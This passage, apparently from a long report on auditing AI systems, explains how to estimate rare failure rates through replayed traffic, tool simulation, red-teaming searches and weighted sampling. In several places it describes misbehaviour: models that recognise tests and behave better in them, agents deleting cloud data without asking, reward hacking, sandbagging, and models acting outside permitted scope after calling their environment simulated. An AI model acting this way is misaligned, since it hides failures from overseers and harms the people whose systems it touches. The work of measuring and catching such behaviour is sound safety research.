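The running example falls between these limits. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would produce about seven failures in 700,000 conversations. An auditor who already had a grader for that failure could estimate its rate to within a factor of about two or three. An auditor without one would have to find the failure in the sample, where it would have only a 17% chance of appearing at least ten times. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. It still relies on adversarial tests for those.

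### Simulating tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model acts through tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files, and those files may since have changed or been deleted. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the responses the tools would have given. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI's own staff, using GPT-5.5 as the candidate. A judge model saw the real and simulated endings of each task side by side and tried to pick the real one. At first the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.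 The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4, the misbehaviour rates were also close to the real ones. This is better evidence than the judge's difficulty in telling simulated endings from real ones, because a simulated ending can look real and still give the model fewer chances to misbehave. However, the original conversation is less useful to the simulator when the new model approaches the task differently, and the sample included only tasks for which the researchers could recover the full state of the code.

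OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later use of Deployment Simulation on 54,218 internal Codex tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this as evidence about use by its own staff, not as a direct measure of safety among customers, whose tasks differ. The judge mistook the simulated endings for real ones 42.6% of the time. In December 2026 OpenAI still listed Deployment Simulation among its methods for measuring alignment.

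### When the model recognises a test

Even perfectly chosen inputs give a biased failure rate if the model behaves differently when it believes that someone is testing it. Suppose the model recognises a share a of the test conversations as tests, and in real use wrongly suspects a test in a share b. Let p_a be its failure rate when it suspects a test and p_u its rate when it does not. If recognition is equally likely on every input, then

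measured rate − real rate = (a − b)(p_a − p_u).

If a model classifies every test input as a test, never classifies an input in real use as one, and never fails on inputs it classifies as tests, auditors will measure a failure rate of zero however often it fails in real use. A larger sample would not reduce this error.

Replaying real conversations reduces the bias by bringing the rate at which a model takes audit inputs for tests closer to the rate for real use. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved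 users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

This measures whether a model can spot a test when asked, not whether it was thinking about one while it worked. The researchers therefore also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In 0.018% of real conversations, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of responses in two groups of conventional alignment tests. On all the measures, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

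Later models have made this harder. In the Codex simulation, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's responses, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The last comparison is not exact because the original traffic came from a mixture of models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed even more signs of awareness.

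Even a low rate of test awareness can hide every failure if the awareness is concentrated in the conversations where failures occur. If awareness were spread evenly, a rate of 9.6% would lead auditors to understate the failure rate by only about a tenth, even if the model behaved perfectly whenever it was aware. But in the running example, every failure comes from a kind of conversation that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the total. If the model took exactly those conversations for tests and behaved well in them, auditors would measure a failure rate of zero, with an overall awareness rate of just 0.1%. This could plausibly happen in unusual or tempting situations, since test designers like to write those too.

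As a check, OpenAI dropped every task in which either model had shown awareness of being tested. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so visible awareness does not explain its advantage. The check misses cases where a model recognises a test without saying so, which is one reason researchers also look for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity. It also discards the suspicious-looking tasks, where failures might be concentrated.

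The bias can also make a model look less safe. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied behaved worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. An auditor therefore cannot correct a failure rate just by knowing how often the model recognised a test, because the effect depends on what the model thought the test was measuring.

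Models can also misclassify real situations as tests. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested Astra before its release, notes in the system card that models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope in earlier security incidents. In the formula, b is then above zero, and failures caused by a model treating a real situation as a test can occur in use.

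### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Few outside auditors can obtain a developer's traffic. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. WildChat's creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

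The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat may help an outsider rank categories of failure by frequency, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two models.

Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full chain of thought either. When the graders couldn't read it, their average error for misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although the difference was small enough to be due to chance. WildChat consists of older ChatGPT conversations, so it may also predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models. It contains nothing comparable to a modern agent's tool use.

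The size of the collection also matters. A hundred thousand conversations would contain, on average, one failure of the kind in the running example. If the auditor found none, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the failure rate. That bound would apply only to people who chatted with GPT-4 in exchange for free access.

### How much can the traffic change before the bound fails?

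An auditor who expects some change can build it into the claim. Let D be the input distribution that the auditor tested and D′ the one that the model meets later. Suppose that no input becomes more than k times as common, so that D′(x) ≤ k D(x) for every input x. If the model itself stays the same, its later failure rate is

p′ = Σ D′(x) f(x) ≤ k Σ D(x) f(x) = k p.

The upper bound on the failure rate in use is therefore k times the bound on the tested rate. After n random answers without a failure, it is 3k/n instead of 3/n. With k = 10, the auditor needs 3 million answers without a failure, instead of 300,000, to show that the rate will stay below 1 in 100,000.

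The later rate reaches k p only if every input that causes failures becomes k times as common. In the running example, this would happen with k = 10 if the failure-prone kind of conversation went from 1 in 1,000 conversations to 1 in 100. The model would then fail 1,000 times a day instead of 100.

The condition also rules out anything new, because an input that had no chance of appearing in the old traffic must have none in the new. If a share s of later traffic breaks the condition, the worst case is that all of it fails, and the bound becomes

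p′ ≤ k p + s.

If one conversation in 1,000 involves a tool or event that could not have appeared in the old traffic, the auditor cannot guarantee a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 without separate evidence about those conversations.

Choosing k takes judgement because long conversations almost never recur word for word, so nobody can measure how much more common each exact input has become. The auditor has to divide conversations into kinds, estimate how much more common each kind might become, and assume that the mix within each kind stays the same. Past changes in traffic give only a minimum for k. If a model's failure rate doubles because its traffic has changed, some inputs must have become at least twice as common, but others may have become far more common without affecting that failure.

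An adversarial user deliberately violates the assumption about the mix. If they know only which kind of conversation is prone to failure and send nothing else, that kind becomes 1,000 times as common in their own traffic. The bound is then 1,000 × 1/100,000, or 1%, which is exactly how often they cause a failure. If the failures all come from particular inputs that fail every time, a user who finds some of those inputs and sends only them will cause a failure on every attempt. For that user, k is at least 100,000 and the bound is 100%.

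Making such inputs rarer in ordinary traffic does not improve the bound. If the developer removes nine-tenths of them, p falls by a factor of ten, but a user who sends only the remaining ones makes k at least ten times as large. If someone publishes a single working prompt, this can have the same effect on everyone's traffic. The developer's protection then depends on how hard it is to find a working input, which a random sample of ordinary conversations does not measure.

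## What does a deliberate search for failures prove?

An auditor can learn how hard a failure is to cause by trying to cause it. The search usually runs as a loop:

1. Propose an input that might make the model fail.
2. Run the model on it.
3. Score the output.
4. Use the score to choose the next input, and repeat.

In a search, unlike in a random sample, the result of one test affects the choice of the next, and the score that guides the search can reward near misses as well as failures. Suppose the shop's chatbot from the first section handles a refund in euros correctly, but only after some confused steps. The auditor might next try a less familiar currency, and then an order paid for in two currencies. The search is getting closer to a failure, even if every answer so far has passed.

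AI developers call this loop red-teaming when people run it by hand. A human red-teamer can follow a hunch and notice a failure that no rule anticipated, but gets through few conversations in a day. Language models write tests much faster. Given a description of an unwanted behaviour, a model can write thousands of questions meant to bring it out, but many may be nearly identical, and none will test for anything outside the description.

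Automated auditing agents both run the tests and score the results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched an open-source agent called Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A researcher supplies a scenario, such as one where a model could hide a mistake from its employer. An "auditor" model then plays the users and tools in a multi-turn conversation with the model being tested, and a "judge" model scores the transcript. According to Anthropic, testing a hypothesis this way takes only minutes of a researcher's time.

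Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the tests harder for a model to recognise. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Version 3.0, released at the same time, separates the auditor from the model under test so that researchers can adjust each on its own. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, trains "investigator agents" to write prompts that bring out a behaviour described in words.

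### What one failure proves

One confirmed failure proves that the model can fail and gives developers a case to study. Like the hand-picked currency questions in the first section, it does not show how often the model fails in use.

Anthropic publishes rough frequencies for some of the failures its automated audits find, but advises caution about them because the audits were designed to find interesting failures, and the scenarios often contain details tailored to the models being tested at the time. Tailoring also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose a search refines a scenario against one model until that model fails in 30% of runs, and a second model then fails in 5% of runs on the same scenario. The second model may be safer, or it may have an equally bad scenario of its own that nobody has looked for. This may partly explain why OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, collected from earlier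 models' failures, predicted changes in failure rates less well than replayed traffic did.

Anthropic also asks whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would behave there as it did in the audit. In Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, models did worse in safety tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often wrongly stated what the test was for. A model may therefore fail in an invented scenario because it misread the scenario. That is still a failure, but developers might need to fix the test before they fix the model.

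### Turning found failures into a lower bound

A search can still show that the failure rate is at least a certain size. The failure rate is the sum of D(x) f(x) over all inputs, and no term in that sum is negative. Adding up the terms for any group of inputs G therefore gives a lower bound:

p ≥ Σ D(x) f(x), summed over the inputs x in G.

Long conversations almost never recur word for word, so to put a lower bound on the failure rate, the auditor needs to find a failure-prone kind of conversation and know its share of the traffic. In the running example, suppose a search finds the failure-prone kind, which makes up 1 in 1,000 conversations. The auditor grades 1,000 random conversations of that kind and finds ten failures. With 95% confidence, the model fails in at least 0.54% of such conversations, so the overall failure rate is at least 5.4 in a million, or 54 failures a day. The true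 number is 100 a day. The search gives no upper bound, because the model might also fail in kinds of conversation the auditor never tried.

The failure probability f(x) of a single input can also be too small to measure by running the input repeatedly. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, including those it hardly ever gives. An auditor with access to these probabilities can write a failing answer and look up how likely the model is to produce it. Since f(x) is the total probability of all failing answers, it is at least as large as the probability of that one.

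One failing answer gives a very low bound, because the model could phrase the same failure in countless ways. The auditor can do better with a second model that writes many different failing answers. Let m(y) be the probability that the audited model gives answer y to input x, and q(y) the probability that the second model writes it. If the second model writes only failing answers, then

ln f(x) ≥ average of [ln m(y) − ln q(y)], over answers y drawn from q.

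The inequality holds because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. Suppose the second model chooses among four failing answers with equal probability. The audited model gives those answers probabilities of 4, 4, 1 and 1 in a million. The total is 10 in a million, and the formula gives a lower bound of 8 in a million. The auditor could add up four probabilities directly, but the formula also works when there are too many failing answers to list.

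Transluce calls its version of this idea the propensity bound and uses it to guide its investigator agents. When failures are rare, almost every prompt an agent tries scores zero, so the agent has nothing to learn from. The bound can rise from one in a billion to one in a million while every sampled answer still passes, so the agent can use it to see which prompts are closer to causing a failure.

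Developers of closed models seldom let outsiders look up the probability of an arbitrary answer, so the method works best for internal audits and open models. The bound also applies only to the prompts the agent wrote. A prompt with a high failure probability adds almost nothing to the overall rate if real users never send anything like it.

### When the search finds nothing

The rule of three does not apply to a deliberate search, because the auditor did not draw the inputs from real use. If the auditor tries 100,000 inputs and finds no failures, the failure rate in real use could still be above 3 in 100,000, because those inputs might all be variations on a wrong guess about what causes failures.

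When a search finds no failure, the strength of that evidence depends on the search's *power*, the probability that it would have found a failure if there was one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some hidden bad habit, and that the search never reports a habit that isn't there. If the search has 90% power, finding nothing lowers the auditor's probability to 9%. If it has 20% power, the probability falls only to 44%.

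Researchers measure a search's power by planting failures. They give a model a known fault, through further training or hidden instructions, and ask an auditor who does not know what the fault is to find it. The share of planted faults that the auditor finds estimates the search's power. They also include models with no planted fault, to count false alarms.

OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models read the logs of other AI agents. GPT-5 caught about 98% of cases of reward hacking, in which an agent games its score instead of doing the task, but missed some subtle ones. Detection rates for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, were 71% to 81%, and all of those cases were synthetic. About three in five flags were false alarms.

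Those auditors read logs that already contained the misbehaviour. A search must also provoke the failure, so its power is the probability of provoking the failure multiplied by the probability of then recognising it. If a search provokes the failure 30% of the time and the judge recognises it 98% of the time, the power is about 29%, and a perfect judge would raise it only to 30%.

Whole searches have had mixed results. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its pre-release audits can catch an "overt saboteur", a model trained to sabotage the company openly. A model that conceals its behaviour is harder to catch. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) cites a finding from AuditBench, a set of models with planted behaviours, that current auditing systems largely fail against models hardened to resist them.

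Rosu and Wang tried to train a better auditor by rewarding it for finding behaviours that they had planted in a model's instructions. Their first two reward schemes backfired because the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. They had more success when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and rewarded the better one. They also needed half the models used in training to have nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. After this training, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. These scores cannot be converted directly into a share of hidden faults found, so they cannot be used in the calculation above.

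Tests with planted faults are also often too small to measure power precisely. If an auditor finds all of ten planted faults, the 95% lower limit on the search's power is 74%. If it finds eight of the ten, the limit drops to 49%. Running the search a hundred times on the same ten models would show how reliably it finds those ten faults, but would give little evidence of how well it finds other faults.

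The planted faults must also be as hard to find as the real ones. In the running example, the fault appears in only one kind of conversation, and in only 1% of those. A search that produced 50 conversations of exactly that kind would still have only a 39% chance of finding a failure. An auditor who wants to measure a search's power against such a fault has to plant one that is equally rare, because high scores on faults that appear in half of conversations don't show how well the search finds rare ones.

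### Choosing what to try next

After finding a failure, you can test similar inputs or different ones. Testing similar inputs usually finds more failures sooner, but it can miss a separate fault. In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) studied this trade-off with an agent that combines a language model with a statistical model of past results. The language model proposes each test by choosing one keyword from each of several categories. The statistical model estimates how likely untried combinations are to fail and how uncertain each estimate is. It overrides the language model's choice on a set share of steps.

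In one experiment, Martin and colleagues trained a small image classifier to recognise handwritten digits in ten colours, but left out ten of the 100 combinations. In one version the missing ten were all the sevens, in another they were everything coloured cyan, and in a third they were random. The agent did much better when the gaps formed a pattern. After seeing a cyan 3 and a cyan 5 fail, it could guess that other cyan digits would fail too, whereas one random gap gave no clue to the next. (The comparison may not be entirely fair. With random gaps, the classifier had still seen every digit and every colour, so it may have coped with some of the missing pairs.)

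Martin and colleagues also tested a real system that helps aircraft detect and avoid each other, using 1,440 combinations of weather, season, cloud, time of day and background. The agent found failures faster with the statistical override than with random overrides, and found many more than with no override. Martin and colleagues describe the override in one passage as exploiting known failures and in another as making sure that the search covers new ground, and the result doesn't show which of these helped. A later section discusses how to spread tests deliberately across different kinds of input.

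An auditor can also retest inputs that have already passed, since a prompt that passes five times may fail on the sixtieth attempt. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) asked which of these prompts to retest first. They ran 5,694 safety-test prompts five times each on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, and then 150 times each in a separate run.

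The share of unsafe answers hardly changed, from 7.50% in the short run to 7.54% in the long one, but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Five attempts per prompt were enough to estimate the overall rate on this test set, but they missed about half the prompts that failed in the long run. Of the 4,923 prompts that passed all five attempts, 790 (16.0%) failed at least once in the long run.

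Broadwater and Broadwater then trained a program to predict which prompts were most likely to fail from each prompt's short-run results, wording and meaning. Of the passed prompts it ranked in the top tenth, 40.8% later failed. That tenth contained 25.4% of all the hidden failures, compared with an expected 10% for a random tenth. At 150 answers per prompt, auditors would find one new failing prompt about every 370 answers with the ranking and about every 940 with random choice. For a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, the top tenth contained 18.7% of the hidden failures.

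Much of the benefit came from ranking passed prompts by their similarity to prompts that had already failed. With this ranking, failures were 2.40 times as common in Qwen's top tenth as among all its passed prompts, and the trained program raised this only to 2.54 times. Ranking by length made the search worse for Qwen but better for Gemma.

Some of these hidden failures may be mistakes by the automated judge. In a check of 200 answers, a human disagreed with about a fifth of the judge's failure verdicts. With 150 attempts per prompt, one false alarm in 1,000 answers would make 14% of prompts with no real failures appear to fail at least once. Only 3.8% of the prompts that Gemma had passed later failed, which suggests that false alarms were rarer than one in 1,000, at least on Gemma's answers.

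The method also needs some failures to learn from. Qwen failed on more than one prompt in eight in the first round. In the running example, the auditor's first 20,000 answers usually contain no failures, so there are no failed prompts to compare with the passed ones. Even if the auditor could use some other clue to make the failure-prone kind of conversation 2.5 times as common among the prompts chosen for repetition, 10,000 repeated answers would contain 0.25 failures on average instead of 0.1.

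### Why a search exaggerates what it finds

Suppose an auditor tries 1,000 prompts ten times each, and every prompt has a 10% chance of causing a failure on each try. There is an 80% chance that at least one prompt will fail five or more times. An auditor who reports that prompt's failure rate from those ten tries will claim at least 50%, which is at least five times the true rate. Running the prompt another hundred times and counting only the new answers would correct the mistake.

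The same thing happens when auditors look for patterns among failures. If an auditor divides 80 questions in half 20 times, each time by a different meaningless property, and the model gets about a third of the questions wrong, the largest difference in error rates between halves will typically be more than 20 percentage points. Repantis and colleagues designed a procedure called JANUS to keep such chance differences out of audit reports.

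They demonstrated it on 160 questions that asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a code in a set of linked tables. Some questions needed one lookup to get from a project to its code, and others needed three. The model got 65% of the three-lookup questions wrong and 7.5% of the one-lookup questions wrong. The researchers had built this difficulty into the questions, so they knew the pattern was real and could test whether the procedure would confirm it.

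JANUS starts from a list of yes-or-no properties, which the auditor must fix before looking at the errors. The demonstration used ten, such as whether a question needed a long chain of lookups. The auditor splits the questions into a discovery half and a holdout half. For each property, the auditor then measures how much the error rate in the discovery half differs between questions with and without it. The program then makes "decoys" by shuffling a property's yes and no labels at random among the questions. A decoy has no real connection with the errors, so any difference it shows is due to chance.

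The decoys show how large a difference must be to deserve attention. If K decoys stand in for L real properties, the estimated share of false findings at a given threshold is

(L/K) × (decoys above the threshold) / (real properties above the threshold).

For instance, if 4 of 200 decoys (2%) passed a threshold, then on average about 0.2 properties out of the ten real ones would pass it by luck. If six real properties passed, the estimated share of false findings would be 0.2/6, or about 3%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. It then measures the surviving patterns again in the holdout half and confirms those that point the same way and still show a difference of at least ten points.

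Six patterns passed both stages, and five of them were versions of the long-chain difficulty. The three largest differences in the discovery half were 67, 55 and 44 points, and they shrank to 48, 42 and 34 in the holdout half. The three smallest grew from 27, 27 and 25 points to 42, 30 and 30. The largest differences in the discovery half were partly due to luck, as is generally the case when someone ranks noisy measurements, and that luck did not carry over to new questions. An auditor should therefore report the holdout figure.

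The holdout check seems to matter more than the decoys. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained, the decoy stage alone produced at least one false pattern in 11.0% of trials, and the holdout check cut this to 3.3%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, a standard statistical correction for testing many properties, found the same six patterns in the real data. With the shuffled errors, it produced false patterns in fewer trials than the decoys did, 5.4% before the holdout check and 1.4% after it.

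Such strict checks miss many real patterns in small samples. With 160 questions, JANUS would confirm a single real difference of 15 points less than 9% of the time. It would have an 80% chance of confirming a difference of about 36 points. JANUS confirmed nothing on two public benchmarks, but Repantis and colleagues caution that moderate differences could still exist there.

Rare failures make the problem worse. The 160 questions produced 58 errors, but an auditor of a well-trained model may have only six. If all six involve refunds, splitting them leaves about three in each half. It is better to treat the link to refunds as a guess and test it on a random sample of new conversations about refunds.

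### Combining searches with other tests

In December 2026 OpenAI grouped Deployment Simulation with monitoring as one of three ways it measures alignment, alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing. It has explained elsewhere why it needs all three. Fixed tests can miss failures that nobody anticipated. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that when staff began using a model built for very long tasks, the model failed in new ways that the existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited use. OpenAI still relies on traditional tests for situations too rare for simulation to measure.

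Each part of the audit can also inform the others. If a search finds a failure that an audit of replayed conversations was likely to miss, the auditor can write a grader for it and use the same replay to estimate how often the failure occurs. The developer can also add the failure to its fixed tests to check that it does not return in the next model.

Outsiders have rarely been able to examine how well a developer's own tests work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception and reward hacking. The review will start in early December 2026, and Transluce's staff will be able to read the models' full chains of thought and many transcripts from earlier tests. They may publish results only for models that OpenAI has released, and OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential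 information. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

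## How can a biased sample still yield an unbiased failure rate?

A deliberate search finds failures but gives no failure rate, because nobody knows how strongly it favoured the inputs that failed. An auditor who controls and records that bias can estimate a rate from the same failures. In the first section, an auditor of a shop's chatbot found about 20 failures among 40 currency questions. Such questions make up 1% of the traffic, so they add 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5%, to the overall failure rate. If a random sample of the other questions contains no failures, the estimate for all the traffic is 0.5%, which matches the true rate.

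### Sampling each kind of input separately

This is *stratified sampling*. The auditor divides the inputs into groups, called strata, and samples at random within each. If stratum h makes up a share W_h of real use, and k_h of the n_h answers graded there fail, then

estimated failure rate = Σ W_h k_h / n_h, summed over all strata.

The estimate is right on average however the auditor divides the tests, as long as every stratum gets some. The division does affect how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. If p_h is the true failure rate in stratum h, then

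variance = Σ W_h² p_h (1 − p_h) / n_h.

Jerzy Neyman published a rule in 1934 that makes this variance as small as possible. Under *Neyman allocation*, the number of tests in each stratum is proportional to W_h √(p_h (1 − p_h)), so strata get more tests if they are larger or have a more even mix of passes and failures. If the chatbot got one in 1,000 of its other questions wrong, currency questions would get about 14% of the tests, although they are only 1% of the traffic.

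The rule depends on the failure rates the auditor wants to measure. Auditors can estimate them from a small pilot sample, but a pilot may contain no failures from a stratum, and the rule then gives that stratum no further tests. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) simulated five strata with error rates from 2% to 35%. Two methods that treated the pilot estimates as exact had squared errors up to 38 and 79 times those of the best possible allocation. Giving every stratum the same number of tests kept the squared error below 1.5 times the best. The paper's own method, which allows for the uncertainty in the pilot, stayed within about 15% of the best.

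*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a simpler safeguard. It takes ten pilot cases from each stratum and adds half a failure and half a success to the counts, so a stratum with no failures in its pilot gets an estimated failure rate of 4.5% instead of zero. This prevents the worst mistakes, but ten cases are usually too few to detect rare failures. In the running example, where a kind of conversation that makes up 1 in 1,000 of the traffic fails 1% of the time, neither pilot would contain a failure nine times out of ten. The auditor would then divide the remaining tests in proportion to each stratum's size, and the failure-prone kind would get about 30 of the 20,000 tests, compared with 20 under random sampling.

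### Weighting individual failures

*Importance sampling* extends the same correction to single inputs. The auditor draws inputs from a proposal distribution q in place of the real distribution D. Multiplying and dividing each term of the failure rate by q(x) gives

p = Σ D(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) [D(x)/q(x)] f(x).

The second sum is the average of [D(x)/q(x)] f(x) over inputs drawn from q. The auditor can therefore draw n inputs from q, grade one answer to each, and calculate

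estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ w(x), summed over the draws that fail,

where w(x) = D(x)/q(x) is the importance weight.

This works only if q(x) is above zero for every input that occurs in real use and can fail. For example, if an auditor retested only the tenth of prompts that Broadwater and Broadwater ranked as riskiest, the other prompts could not be selected, and no weighting of the results could give the failure rate for the whole set.

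The auditor also needs to know the weights, which are the ratios D(x)/q(x). The auditor can know this ratio even though nobody knows how likely a particular long conversation is. If the auditor picks conversations from a pool and favours one kind by a fixed factor, that factor determines the ratio. When a language model writes the test conversations, the ratio is usually unknown.

From an identity that Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives for the variance, the standard error as a fraction of the failure rate is

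√[(w̄/p − 1)/n],

where w̄ is the average weight of the failures that occur in real use. Plain random sampling has w̄ = 1. For rare failures, a proposal with w̄ = 0.01 needs about a hundredth as many draws for the same precision.

If every input either always fails or never does, the ideal proposal is the real distribution restricted to the failures. Every draw is then a failure with weight p, so a single draw gives the exact failure rate. But the auditor would have to know p to calculate that weight. If the same input can fail on one run and pass on another, the best proposal is proportional to D(x)√f(x), where D(x) is the input's probability under the real distribution and f(x) is its chance of failing. For rare failures, this matches Neyman's rule.

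### The running example, with a good guess and a bad one

Suppose the auditor now suspects the right kind of conversation. Half of the 20,000 draws come from ordinary traffic and half from the suspected kind. A conversation of that kind is about 500 times as likely in this mixture as in real use, so its weight is about 0.002. Every other conversation has a weight of 2.

The sample will contain about 100 failures, nearly all from the suspected kind. The estimate is 100 × 0.002/20,000, or 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 10% of that. Random sampling would need 10 million graded responses to be as precise.

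Now suppose the overall failure rate is the same, but the suspected kind accounts for only some of the failures and the rest are scattered through ordinary traffic. The table gives rates per million conversations, and the true rate is 10 in every row.

| Failures outside the suspected kind | Failures usually seen | Usual estimate | Standard error the auditor calculates | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
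| None | 100 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One in ten | 90 | 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Half | 50 | 5 | 0.7 | 22 |

In the last row, the 10,000 ordinary conversations have only a 5% chance of containing one of the scattered failures. In the other 95% of audits, the auditor sees about 50 failures, all from the suspected kind, and reports half the true rate with a narrow error bar. When a scattered failure does appear, its weight of 2 adds 100 per million to the estimate, making it about ten times too high. The estimate is still unbiased because these errors cancel over many audits, but an auditor who carries out only one will be left with one error or the other.

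A common check is the *effective sample size*,

n_e = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

which falls when a few draws carry most of the weight. It can expose a clumsy proposal. Owen estimates the chance that a ten-task software project expected to take about 18 days will take more than 70. Making every task four times as long on average gave an effective sample size of 4.9 from 10,000 draws, with 43% of the weight on one draw. Lengthening only the four tasks that determine the finishing date worked far better, and cut the variance to about 1/1,200 of that from plain sampling.

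The check cannot detect failures that are missing from the sample. In the last row of the table, the 50 failures have equal weights, so their effective sample size is 50 and nothing looks wrong. If the sample includes one of the scattered failures, the effective sample size drops to about 1.1. The check therefore gives a warning only in audits that happen to find a scattered failure. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes the same danger in tests of self-driving systems, where an estimate can be far too low and still pass the standard checks.

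*Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) proposed drawing some inputs from ordinary traffic as a precaution. If a share α of the draws comes from D, then q(x) is at least αD(x), so no weight can exceed 1/α. For rare failures, this keeps the variance below about 1/α times that of random sampling. If only 1% of the draws had come from ordinary traffic, one scattered failure could have had a weight of nearly 100. If none had, the estimate in the last row would have stayed at half the true failure rate, however many conversations the auditor graded.

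An auditor should therefore report a separate upper bound on the failure rate of traffic outside the suspected kind. By the rule of three, 10,000 ordinary conversations without a failure put that rate below 3 in 10,000, or 300 per million. This is looser than the bound of 150 per million from 20,000 random conversations without a failure. The auditor has measured the suspected kind precisely but knows less about everything else. To show that the rest fails less than once in a million, the auditor would still need 3 million conversations without a failure.

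Finding 10,000 conversations of a kind that makes up 1 in 1,000 also means sorting through about 10 million, probably with a classifier that takes little compute. If the classifier misses a tenth of the failure-prone conversations, the failures in those it misses count as scattered, and the effect is much the same as in the middle row of the table.

### Letting another model choose the tests

An auditor with no particular suspicion about where a model fails can use a second model, called a surrogate, to predict its errors. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced this approach for cases where unlabelled test inputs are plentiful but correct labels are expensive. The surrogate estimates the expected error on each of the N inputs in a pool. The auditor draws each input x with a probability q(x) proportional to that estimate and gives the result a weight of about 1/(N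 q(x)). The exact weights also account for never picking the same input twice. Every input keeps some minimum chance of selection, so a poor surrogate makes the estimated failure rate less precise but does not bias it.

For the same precision, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the simpler image collections and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which is harder. The choice of surrogate mattered. When Kossen and colleagues used the tested model's own uncertainty to choose the tests, active testing did worse than random sampling in one experiment. They also found that a model's uncertainty can understate the loss on its most confident mistakes by orders of magnitude. A group of similar models, trained separately, caught most of those mistakes.

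Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, 2025) reduced the method's computation enough to use it on language models. Their surrogate learns from a few labelled examples in its prompt, needs no further training, and can be a tenth the size of the tested model. On four text-classification tasks, the typical squared error was 32% lower than with random sampling, so the method needs about a third fewer labels to reach the same error.

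One of the tests failed because of wrong labels. The method tends to select inputs whose labels look surprising, and in a collection of film reviews, 75% of the 45 inputs with the highest loss were mislabeled. An auditor who samples suspicious conversations could likewise collect a grader's mistakes along with real failures.

Berrada and colleagues also calculate an error estimate from a single run, since an auditor cannot repeat the audit to see how much the result varies. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time. These intervals come from resampling the results already collected, so in the running example they would also miss the scattered failures.

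The weights can cause problems when models write out full answers instead of picking a category. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted Berrada and colleagues' method to such tasks and found it no better than random sampling. The surrogate sometimes assigned a low selection probability to inputs that were difficult for the tested model, and the few of these that were selected had very large weights.

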